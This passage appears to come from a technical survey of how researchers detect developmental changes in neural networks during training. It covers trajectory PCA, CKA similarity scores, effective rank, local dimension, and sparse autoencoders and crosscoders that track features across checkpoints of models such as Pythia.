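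A walk with equal steps is therefore too easy a comparison. A better control would be an artificial path that moves in random directions, with each step as long as the distance the outputs moved between the corresponding neighbouring checkpoints. If many such paths turn at about the same step as the real one, the real path's turn is poor evidence of an event.

Hoogland and colleagues accept the objection and say the random walk's curves should be the null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out first. They recommend plotting each component separately against time. When they compared these plots with those of a simulated walk in 10,000 dimensions, many of the networks' components resembled the walk's waves only in certain parts of training. That counts against a uniform random walk, but a walk with steps of varying length also produces stretched and squeezed waves.

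They also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing every wave-like path as meaningless. To further support the forms, they measured the network's distance from each one using unsmoothed outputs, and that distance stayed nearly level around the dates they had found. Smoothing is therefore unlikely to have created the forms, but this test doesn't rule out the kind of bend a random walk has.

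A control run in which the event doesn't happen would also help. A one-layer language model can't ordinarily develop induction heads, so if a form with the same content and timing appeared in one, it would have to come from something else. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model, but they report its learning coefficient and several behavioural scores, not trajectory PCA.

In the retitled version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues don't use trajectory PCA. They divide training into stages using the learning coefficient alone, and forms appear in neither the main text nor the list of appendices. They cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying the loss with dimensionality reduction. The account of what the language model learned is much the same in both versions because it never depended on the forms.

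### Comparing many training runs in one plot

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used trajectory PCA to compare training runs of networks that learn to fit linear relationships from examples. Each input sequence contains 16 pairs of a question x and an answer y. A hidden rule, called the task, produces each y by multiplying the eight numbers in x by eight fixed weights, summing the results and adding random noise. The network has to infer the rule from earlier pairs to predict the next y.

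The researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data, which they call task diversity, from one to 32,768, and also trained a network that received a new task every time. A network can solve this problem well in two ways. It can memorise the training tasks and average them, weighting each by its probability given the examples so far. It can also use ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while keeping the weights small, which works equally well on tasks the network has never encountered.

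A version with a single weight shows how the two strategies differ. Suppose the only example so far is x = 1 and y = 2, and the noise has a variance of 0.125, as in the experiment. Ridge regression estimates the weight as

xy / (x² + 0.125) = 2 / 1.125 = 1.78.

If the training data contained only two tasks, with weights of 1 and 2.5, a network that has memorised them gives each task a probability proportional to exp(−(y − weight × x)² / 0.25). The task with a weight of 2.5 is about 20 times as probable as the other, and the probability-weighted average of the two weights is 2.43. The two strategies differ most at the beginning of a sequence and converge on the same answer as examples accumulate.

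Memorising gives the lowest possible loss for any fixed set of tasks, but its advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Earlier research found that networks trained on a moderate number of tasks first approach ridge regression, then move away from it towards the memorised tasks. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge.

The researchers used joint trajectory PCA, which places the checkpoints of all the networks in one table. They chose 512 sequences from one task that was in every training set and recorded the network's 16 predictions for each, which gave 8,192 columns. Each of the 24 networks contributed 2,203 rows. Because all the networks' paths share the same components, their positions can be compared directly. Separate analyses would give each network its own components, so two similar plots could show unrelated changes.

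The researchers also calculated the predictions of the two ideal strategies, ridge regression and memorising, and marked them on the finished plot. They left these predictions out of the PCA, so they could not influence the components. Even so, the second component largely separated the two strategies. Predictions early in a sequence, where the strategies differ most, contributed more to this component than later ones. The first component mostly followed the loss on the shared task, and so measured general progress.

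Networks trained on few tasks moved directly to the memorising strategy. As the number of tasks increased, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning to memorisation. After training, networks with up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorising strategy, and those with 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks ended in between.

These two components accounted for only 27.5 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for the first two components of a single random walk. A low share is not surprising when many networks develop in different directions, but it means that the plot omits most of the variation. Paths that seem to meet could be far apart in the other dimensions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured distances to the ideal strategies using all the predictions, which is a better way to tell whether a network was close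 to ridge regression.

The random-walk objection also applies to these bends. Carroll and colleagues say that turning points in such plots may not reflect a meaningful signal and should be supported by independent evidence. Their evidence was the loss on sequences with new tasks, which ridge regression handles well and a memorising network does not. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, this loss fell and then rose, reaching its lowest point when the second component turned. This was at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128.

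Comparing the networks gives further evidence that the turn is not an artefact. They all started from the same weights and used the same list of checkpoints, so a turn that depended only on the list would come at the same step in every run. Differences in learning speed could shift an artificial turn, but they would not explain why the loss on new tasks reached its minimum at the same time as the turn.

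The plot depends on the choice of checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues combined checkpoints every 100 steps with others at logarithmic intervals, which are dense early in training and sparse later. Using only the logarithmic checkpoints gave similar paths, but using only the evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different paths. They take this to mean that other kinds of variation dominate when late training has more weight. The choice of inputs mattered less, since the results were similar with any number of sequences from 16 up.

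The researchers used trajectory PCA to track how the networks' outputs changed during training, and the learning coefficient to explain why they changed that way. Their explanation relies on the Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity, which favours complex solutions only later. If memorising more tasks takes a more complex network, the trade-off should favour ridge regression at first and memorising later. With more tasks, the switch should come later, because memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss gets smaller.

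The estimates partly confirmed this. Among networks that ended up memorising, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at around the number of tasks where transient ridge began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and it may mean that those networks had only partly memorised the tasks. They estimated the coefficient only for fully trained networks, so these results do not show whether it would have detected the turn during training. The theory also predicts that every network trained on a fixed set of tasks should eventually move away from ridge regression, but those with 362 or more tasks had not done so when training ended at step 150,000. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether they would have done so with longer training.

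Together, the path and the loss on new tasks are strong evidence that these networks changed from one way of predicting to another, but they don't show how the networks computed their predictions. Carroll and colleagues note that a network may match ridge regression on the sequences they tested but not on every input, and they suggest studying its internal computation to find out. Trajectory PCA could help by showing which checkpoints to examine.

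## What do similarity and dimension scores of activations register?

A network can rearrange its internal activity without changing its outputs, and trajectory PCA of the outputs would miss such a change. To look for it, researchers can run two checkpoints on the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are. They can also measure a property of each checkpoint's activations separately, such as the number of directions in which they vary, and track it through training.

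### How CKA compares two checkpoints

The most popular similarity score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The researcher chooses a layer and records its activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Table X comes from one checkpoint and table Y from the other. After subtracting each column's average,

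CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. This is the linear version, which almost everyone uses.

CKA can also be computed by comparing pairs of inputs. For each checkpoint, this means calculating the dot product of the activations for every pair. The dot product is large if both inputs produce strong activations in the same direction. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two checkpoints' lists of dot products. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are nearly orthogonal.

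CKA stays the same if all the activations rotate together or grow by the same factor, but it changes if some directions grow more than others. Earlier scores used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for combinations of neurons at one checkpoint that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations at the other, then averages the correlations. CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, so a direction with little variation counts as much as a dominant one. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property gives the same result for almost any activations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, which makes the score useless. Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of directions with little variation. SVCCA discards them before the comparison, and PWCCA gives more weight to combinations that account for more of the activations.

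To find when a network changes during training, researchers calculate CKA for every pair of checkpoints and arrange the results in a square grid. Suppose a layer's activations vary in two perpendicular directions. The variance along the first is always 1, and the variance along the second is 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.2 at four checkpoints.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
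| Checkpoint 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.447 | 0.414 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.534 | 0.502 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 0.447 | 0.534 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.414 | 0.502 | 0.999 | 1 |

Checkpoints 1 and 2 form one block of high values, and checkpoints 3 and 4 form another. The boundary between the blocks shows when the change happened. If the second direction had grown steadily, the values would have declined smoothly away from the diagonal. The second direction already existed at checkpoint 2, so the boundary doesn't mark the appearance of anything new.

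### A new direction that barely lowers the score

A new mechanism may write its result into the activations along a direction that the network did not use before. Suppose that a layer has 100 perpendicular directions with a variance of 1 each, and that training adds one more with variance s and changes nothing else. Then

CKA between the two checkpoints = √(100 / (100 + s²)).

| Variance of the new direction | Its share of all variance | CKA |
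|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 |

A new direction as strong as the others lowers CKA only to 0.995, which is easy to mistake for ordinary drift. Most mechanisms would have even less effect, because they are active on few inputs. A direction that is as strong as the others when active, but is active on only one input in 100, has a variance of about 0.01 and leaves CKA above 0.999999.

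The formula uses the square of the variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the same dependence for a different change, replacing one principal component of the activations with random values of the same variance.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured this insensitivity on the language model BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe on the remaining ones to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained with different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97 percent of the components. By then, the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 percent;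 guessing would give 50 percent.

Other scores passed their thresholds sooner. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining gap, did so with about 85 percent of components removed and accuracy at about 70 percent. PWCCA did so with about 55 percent removed and accuracy at about 75 percent, but it was also far more sensitive to the random seed. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two models trained from different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

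The threshold in this test is high for comparing checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run usually differ much less than two separately trained networks, so a smaller drop in CKA could stand out. To tell, researchers would need to know how much CKA changes between checkpoints when no mechanism forms.

### Large drops without new computation

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where adding a single strong direction lowers CKA to 0.10 even though the original 100 directions and everything they encode are intact. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a similar effect for artificial activations whose components have strengths in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Removing only the largest component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273. For the same activations, the CKA formula gives about 0.96 if only the largest component remains.

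The strongest directions in a model's activations affect CKA the most, but a task can depend on the weaker ones instead. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten strongest directions from the activations of Pythia and OLMo models and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model then scored 84.9 percent, up from 83.8 percent with all directions intact. When they kept only those ten directions, it scored 22.5 percent, about what guessing would give with four options.

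Copying a feature can also change CKA. If one of 100 directions with equal variance spreads from one neuron to 100 identical ones, its variance becomes 100 times as large and CKA drops to 0.20, although the network has no new information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push CKA towards zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise the network doesn't use also lowers CKA between otherwise identical activations.

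Even one unusual input can be enough. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that if one of n inputs moves further and further from the rest, CKA approaches

1/(n − 1) × (squared length of that input's original activations / average squared length) × √D,

where D is the effective number of directions in the original activations. With 10,000 inputs, an input of typical length and D = 100, the limit is 0.001. The input has to move a long way, since CKA is still about 0.7 when it has moved 30 times the typical length. But the shift may have no effect on the network's answers. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, that layer computes exactly what it did before.

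Such outliers have misled researchers before. Davari and colleagues recount that CKA maps of very large image classifiers showed a block of layers with nearly identical activations, and that researchers later traced the block to a few dominant images. Those maps compared layers, but outliers could produce similar blocks in a map of checkpoints. Repeating the calculation without the inputs that have the largest activations would be a simple way to check for this.

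### Three phases in image classifiers

In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, for up to 4,000 passes through the data, long after the networks had fitted every training image. They mapped the CKA similarity of each layer's activations between many pairs of points in training.

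They divide training into three phases. The network first learns general features, then memorises mislabelled or unusual images, and finally keeps changing while it fits the training data perfectly. They set the second boundary where the training error falls below 0.001, a criterion that doesn't depend on CKA. They found no consistent rule for the first boundary and placed it by eye using the CKA maps, so a match between that boundary and the blocks is not independent evidence for the phases. However, the boundary also lies near the point where the error on unusual images falls fastest.

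The blocks matched the phases in only some layers, which in ResNet-18 included the first layer and the output of the last group of layers. In the vision transformer, the blocks were clearer and appeared at the same time in most layers. Blocks were also clearer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's updates.

Late in training with Adam, the activations of ResNet-18's first layer became more similar to those of the untrained network than to those from the period when the network classified new images best. The effect disappeared when Sharon and Dar changed a setting that effectively switches off Adam's rescaling, so it depends on the optimiser. CKA also overstated this layer's stability. The CKA scores stayed high throughout, but classifiers trained on the layer's activations at different times disagreed considerably about how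 to label images.

Sharon and Dar link the blocks to what the network had fitted at each stage, which is evidence that something changed, but they did not look for the components responsible. Similarity maps can still help researchers choose checkpoints for closer study. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a map of correlations between activations, and task accuracy, to choose which checkpoints to compare feature by feature.

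### Better results with almost no change in CKA

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used CKA in *PRISM*, a study of how language models learn to reason. They first trained existing models of about eight billion parameters on about 27 billion more tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text, a stage called mid-training. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for correct solutions to problems. The table shows the lowest CKA in any layer between the start and end of each stage, measured on mathematical prompts, and the percentage of correct answers on 200 competition problems.

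| Model | CKA across mid-training | Correct answers | CKA across reinforcement learning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.63 | 16.9 → 75.5 | 0.9997 | 75.5 → 79.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.78 | 2.6 → 43.1 | 0.9996 | 43.1 → 64.6 |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | 66.6 → 61.6 | 0.9993 | 61.6 → 83.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised LLaMA's score by half and Nemotron-H's by more than 21 percentage points, but CKA stayed above 0.999. On ordinary web and encyclopedia text, CKA was at least 0.9998. The largest drop in CKA came during Nemotron-H's mid-training, when its results got slightly worse. So the size of a change in CKA is a poor guide to how much a model's abilities have changed.

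This doesn't prove that CKA missed a new mechanism, because Runwal and colleagues did not look for one. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5 percent of the weights by more than 1 percent, and the models may just have used existing abilities more reliably. The measurement also left out much of what could have changed, because it compared activations on fixed texts rather than on the models' own solutions, where the reasoning takes place. Runwal and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of a text, so a change at one position in 100 shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

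Each comparison used only 200 texts, which is another reason for caution. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual CKA estimate is inflated for small samples. For two unrelated sets of random activations, its expected value is roughly d / (d + n), where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. With 200 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the width of LLaMA-3.1's layers, that is 0.95. Real activations vary in far fewer directions, which reduces the inflation. The low scores for mid-training also show that CKA could fall in these models. Corrected estimators remove much of the bias, but *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased.

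Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect on CKA. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. CKA with the original models dropped to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers. But part of the ability was there before fine-tuning. In the largest model, training only the word embeddings and a simple output layer gave a score of 44.7 out of 100, compared with 26.1 when the same was done to an untrained network and 65.8 for full fine-tuning. The drop in CKA therefore can't show how much of the ability was new.

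### Effective rank and spectral decay

Effective rank describes the activations of one checkpoint, so it needs no second checkpoint for comparison. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the ith principal component,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A network's effective rank can fall when it gains a direction. If activations vary equally along 100 directions, their effective rank is 100. Adding another direction with the same variance raises it to 101, but instead adding one with 100 times the variance lowers it to 20.

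A related score is the spectral decay exponent, α. In language models, the variance of the ith component is roughly proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means the variance is more concentrated. With α = 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth.

Li and colleagues calculated both scores from the last-layer activations at the last token of each text, in Pythia and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

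| Phase | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls quickly | The learning rate was rising, and outputs were repetitive |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions became more like short-phrase statistics |
| Compression | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rose sharply |

To link the expansion to memorised phrases, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a simple statistical model. That model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it there. In 72 percent of cases, the run was at most four tokens long. The correlation between the two models' probabilities rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly after that. Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases, so the two phases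 aren't clearly separate. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model also had further rises and falls later in training.

Compression can occur without any mechanism for handling long contexts, which gives reason to doubt Li and colleagues' suggestion that the models learn to use longer contexts during compression. The effective rank of their own toy model also rises and then falls, although the model is a linear classifier with no attention or context. The classifier first separates the common classes, then fits the rare ones into directions it already uses. Compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the network had enough dimensions for every class. The warm-up phase may likewise reflect the learning-rate schedule rather than a new mechanism. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and they did not identify a component behind any of the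 phases.

Effective rank also fell throughout reinforcement learning in Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model based on LLaMA-3.1. The same kind of training left CKA almost unchanged in *PRISM*, but the two studies used different models, so they don't show that effective rank is more sensitive than CKA. After reinforcement learning, Tülu 3.1 solved more competition problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. This fits better with the model relying more on a few of its existing strategies than with it gaining a new one.

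### Local dimension and grokking

Effective rank counts the directions needed to describe all the activations together, even if they lie on a shape with fewer dimensions. Points on a circle have an effective rank of 2, but the circle's local dimension is 1 because a point can move along it only forwards or backwards.

*Less is More* (2025) estimates local dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the share of points whose second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first is x^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. The paper makes a separate estimate in the neighbourhood of each token's activations and averages the results.

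They tested the method on small transformers that learned addition modulo 197. Networks trained on at least a quarter of all sums grokked, while those trained on 10 or 15 percent did not within 60,000 steps. The local dimension rose in every network during the first few thousand steps. It then fell in the networks that grokked, starting at about the time their accuracy on new sums began to rise, and stayed nearly flat in the others. They calculated the dimension using only training examples, on which all the networks were almost perfect.

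The networks that failed to grok are a valuable control, but they also had less training data, which could itself affect the dimension. Cullen and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the learning coefficient on this kind of task, also using only training data. Local dimension gives a comparable signal without sampling the weights.

Outside grokking, a fall in local dimension can have other causes. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on customer-service dialogues, the dimension fell clearly on similar dialogues but hardly fell on Wikipedia articles or Reddit comments. In a model trained to recognise emotions, it fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. In these cases, the dimension reflected how closely the network had adapted to one kind of text. The researchers did not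 examine how any of the networks computed their answers, so even in the grokking experiment, the fall shows when generalisation improved but does not establish when the circuit behind it formed.

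## Can single features be followed from one checkpoint to the next?

A feature is a property of the input, such as a noun being plural, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. CKA and effective rank each summarize all of a layer's activations in a single number, so a feature that is active on few inputs hardly affects either measure. Researchers can instead split the activations into separate features and follow each one through training. Single neurons are a poor substitute for features because superposition makes each neuron take part in many of them.

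A sparse autoencoder finds such directions without a list of properties to look for. It is a small auxiliary network that learns to compress and rebuild the activations of one layer. For an activation vector x,

code: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the code is one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of the code at zero, either by penalising active features or by setting all but the few largest entries to zero. An autoencoder for Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, whose activations have 768 numbers, might have 49,152 features and use only 32 of them on any one token.

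### Matching separate dictionaries

The simplest approach is to train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, but the features of each autoencoder are in an arbitrary order, and two autoencoders may not learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one comparison, using autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared. A feature missing from the next checkpoint's autoencoder may therefore still be present in the network.

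The disagreement is only partly noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features have little effect individually, but they lie in the same small regions of activation space each time. Different autoencoders divide these regions into different features. *sparse features through time* reports successfully matching features between the dictionaries of different checkpoints of Pythia's 70-million-parameter model.

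Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, matched features by when they are active. They trained autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and recorded each feature's activity on 20,000 tokens. They paired the features of neighbouring checkpoints one to one and accepted a pair if the correlation between the two features' activity was at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature as born if it came from the later checkpoint and dead if it came from the earlier one.

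About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing all of them raised the loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 for the same number of similarly general but less persistent features. In the 160-million-parameter model, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the effect in the smaller model came from 19 features with unclear meanings, many of which responded to fragments of characters. Removing the 32 features with clearer meanings had almost no effect, so a search limited to features that people can label would have missed most of the effect.

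Stecher and colleagues also report that features appeared and disappeared about 40 times as fast per step in the first 1 percent of training as afterwards. Mismatches between autoencoders could exaggerate this difference. If every comparison produced the same number of false births, the rate of false births per step would be nine times as high between steps 0 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, because the second interval is nine times as long. Training two autoencoders on the same checkpoint and counting the births between them would show how many to expect when the network hasn't changed.

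A failing autoencoder can also make features seem to disappear when the network hasn't lost them. In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The effective rank of the activations fell from 84 to 28, so the activations had changed. But by the end of training, replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data gave 38 active features instead of 37. The drop in active features was a sign that something had changed, but not that the network had lost more than 500 features.

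### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once. All the checkpoints read the same text. At each token, an encoder for each checkpoint processes that checkpoint's activations, and the crosscoder adds up the results to get one shared code. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the code:

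f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c x_c + b_enc), summed over checkpoints c

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c.

Training minimises

Σ ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i,c‖,

where d_i,c is the direction that feature i adds at checkpoint c, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the second sum covers all features and checkpoints. Feature i keeps its number throughout, while its direction and strength can change. If it doesn't help to rebuild a checkpoint's activations, any strength there only adds to the loss, so training pushes the length of d_i,c towards zero. This length is the decoder norm. Plotted over checkpoints, it shows when the feature appears and fades.

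For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm summarises the change:

relative decoder norm = ‖d_i,2‖ / (‖d_i,1‖ + ‖d_i,2‖).

It is near 0 for a feature found only at the first checkpoint, near 1 for one found only at the second, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong at both. The table shows four invented features in a two-neuron network.

| Feature | Direction at checkpoint 1 | Direction at checkpoint 2 | Decoder norms | Relative decoder norm |
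|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.05, 1.0 | 0.95 |
| B | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| D | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.50 |

Feature A is new and feature B is fading. Features C and D get the same score even though D's direction has rotated by 90 degrees, so researchers need to track direction separately.

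The penalty can make a feature seem newer than it is. Suppose a feature contributes s to the activations at one checkpoint whenever it is active, and the decoder supplies m. The loss from this feature is (s − m)² + λm, which is lowest at m = s − λ/2, or at m = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the decoder learns strengths of 0 and 0.8 for a feature whose true strengths at two checkpoints are 0.2 and 1. The feature's relative decoder norm is then 1 instead of 0.83, as if it had been absent from the first checkpoint. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses sparsity artefacts in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat tuning.

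### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. They trained the crosscoders with a penalty that levels off for strong features.

Some features already existed in the untrained network. They weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and usually persisted. Around the same step, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, so matching features by direction would have failed at this point.

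To test whether decoder norms reflect how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, Ge and colleagues trained probes on each checkpoint to predict when each feature was active. Across checkpoints, the probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms. This supports using the norms as a measure of strength, but it doesn't show that the dictionary contains the right features, because the probes' training labels came from the crosscoder's own codes.

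In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits what researchers know about induction heads, but the induction features appeared surprisingly late. Xu found induction circuits in place within the first 2 percent of training, which for Pythia would be before step 3,000. The features may depend on more things than the heads do, or some may have replaced earlier versions of the same features.

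Ge and colleagues found an example of such replacement in the smaller model. Three features responded to long passages of repeated text, each appearing and disappearing abruptly in a different period of training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features, but almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 still used exactly one of them. Someone who looked only at the last feature would wrongly conclude that the network had suddenly begun to represent repetition late in training. Ge and colleagues consider this kind of splitting rare and found it mainly in frequently active features. They suggest that the network gradually refines what a feature responds to, until the crosscoder represents the result as a new feature.

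They also linked features to behaviour. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared earlier in training than features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's choice of verb, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to preserve it. Randomly chosen features had far less effect. In a harder task, choosing between two names, removing the top features impaired the model's performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

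### When does a feature start to matter?

A feature can be strong without affecting the task a researcher cares about. *Crosscoding Through Time* therefore compares how removing a feature affects task performance at different checkpoints. It covers one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. Each crosscoder usually covers three checkpoints and has a dictionary of 16,384 features for the middle layer. The tasks test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject.

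A feature's effect is how much setting it to zero reduces the model's preference for the correct form, measured as a difference in log-probability. Its relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of its effect there divided by the sum of the sizes at all the checkpoints. If removing a feature lowers the preference by 0.2 nats at the first of two checkpoints and by 0.6 at the second, its relative indirect effect at the second is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The score would be the same if removing the feature had raised the preference by 0.2 nats at the first checkpoint, because the calculation leaves out the sign of the effect. The score therefore can't distinguish a feature that becomes more useful from one that stops doing harm.

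The table shows some of the scores for Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90 percent at 4 billion, then levelled off. Yet many features mattered only at 4 billion tokens or only at 286 billion, so the model kept changing how it handled agreement while its accuracy stayed flat. Early features more often responded to particular words or word fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. In BLOOM, shared features replaced some of the separate features for individual languages. For number agreement, languages had more of their most important features in common at the end of training, especially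 languages written in the Latin script.

With only three checkpoints, these dates are very rough. A feature that matters only at 286 billion tokens could have formed at any point after 4 billion. The effects are estimated from gradients. These estimates usually agree well with real ablations but don't guarantee a causal effect.

### A rule for present and gone

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) followed features across layers as well as checkpoints. The team trained a small 12-layer image classifier for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and fitted a separate autoencoder with 960 features to each layer at each sampled epoch.

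They used two methods to measure whether a feature from one autoencoder was present elsewhere. They applied the same autoencoder to the other activations, which fails if the feature's direction has changed. They also looked for the most similar feature in the other autoencoder, which fails if that autoencoder didn't learn it. Both methods compare how the feature ranks the images, and they used the higher of the two correlations.

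A feature is active at a checkpoint if its similarity in any layer exceeds half of its highest similarity anywhere else on the map. It emerges at the start of the first run of three active checkpoints in a row. It disappears at the start of a run of five inactive ones, provided that it doesn't emerge again later. Suppose that the highest similarity in any layer at 12 successive checkpoints is

0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1.

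The threshold is 0.4. The feature emerges at the fourth checkpoint, because the second is an isolated peak, and disappears at the eighth.

The rule filters out brief fluctuations, but its threshold varies by feature. If a feature's best match anywhere has a similarity of only 0.2, the feature counts as present at a similarity of 0.11. Five consecutive inactive checkpoints can also span either 5 epochs or 50, because Järve and colleagues sampled every epoch near the feature's starting point but only every tenth epoch elsewhere.

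They found that features moved between layers, mostly towards earlier ones and mostly in the first part of training. In a crosscoder that reads only one layer, a feature that moves to another layer looks the same as one the network has lost.

Järve and colleagues also argue that two sets of activations can have a high CKA score and still contain different features, which fits CKA's insensitivity to single directions. In their illustration, CKA between one of the deeper layers at the first epoch and the rest of the map shows a single broad trend, while individual features from that layer and epoch follow quite different paths. They don't measure how often CKA misses such differences.

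### A dictionary for the output weights

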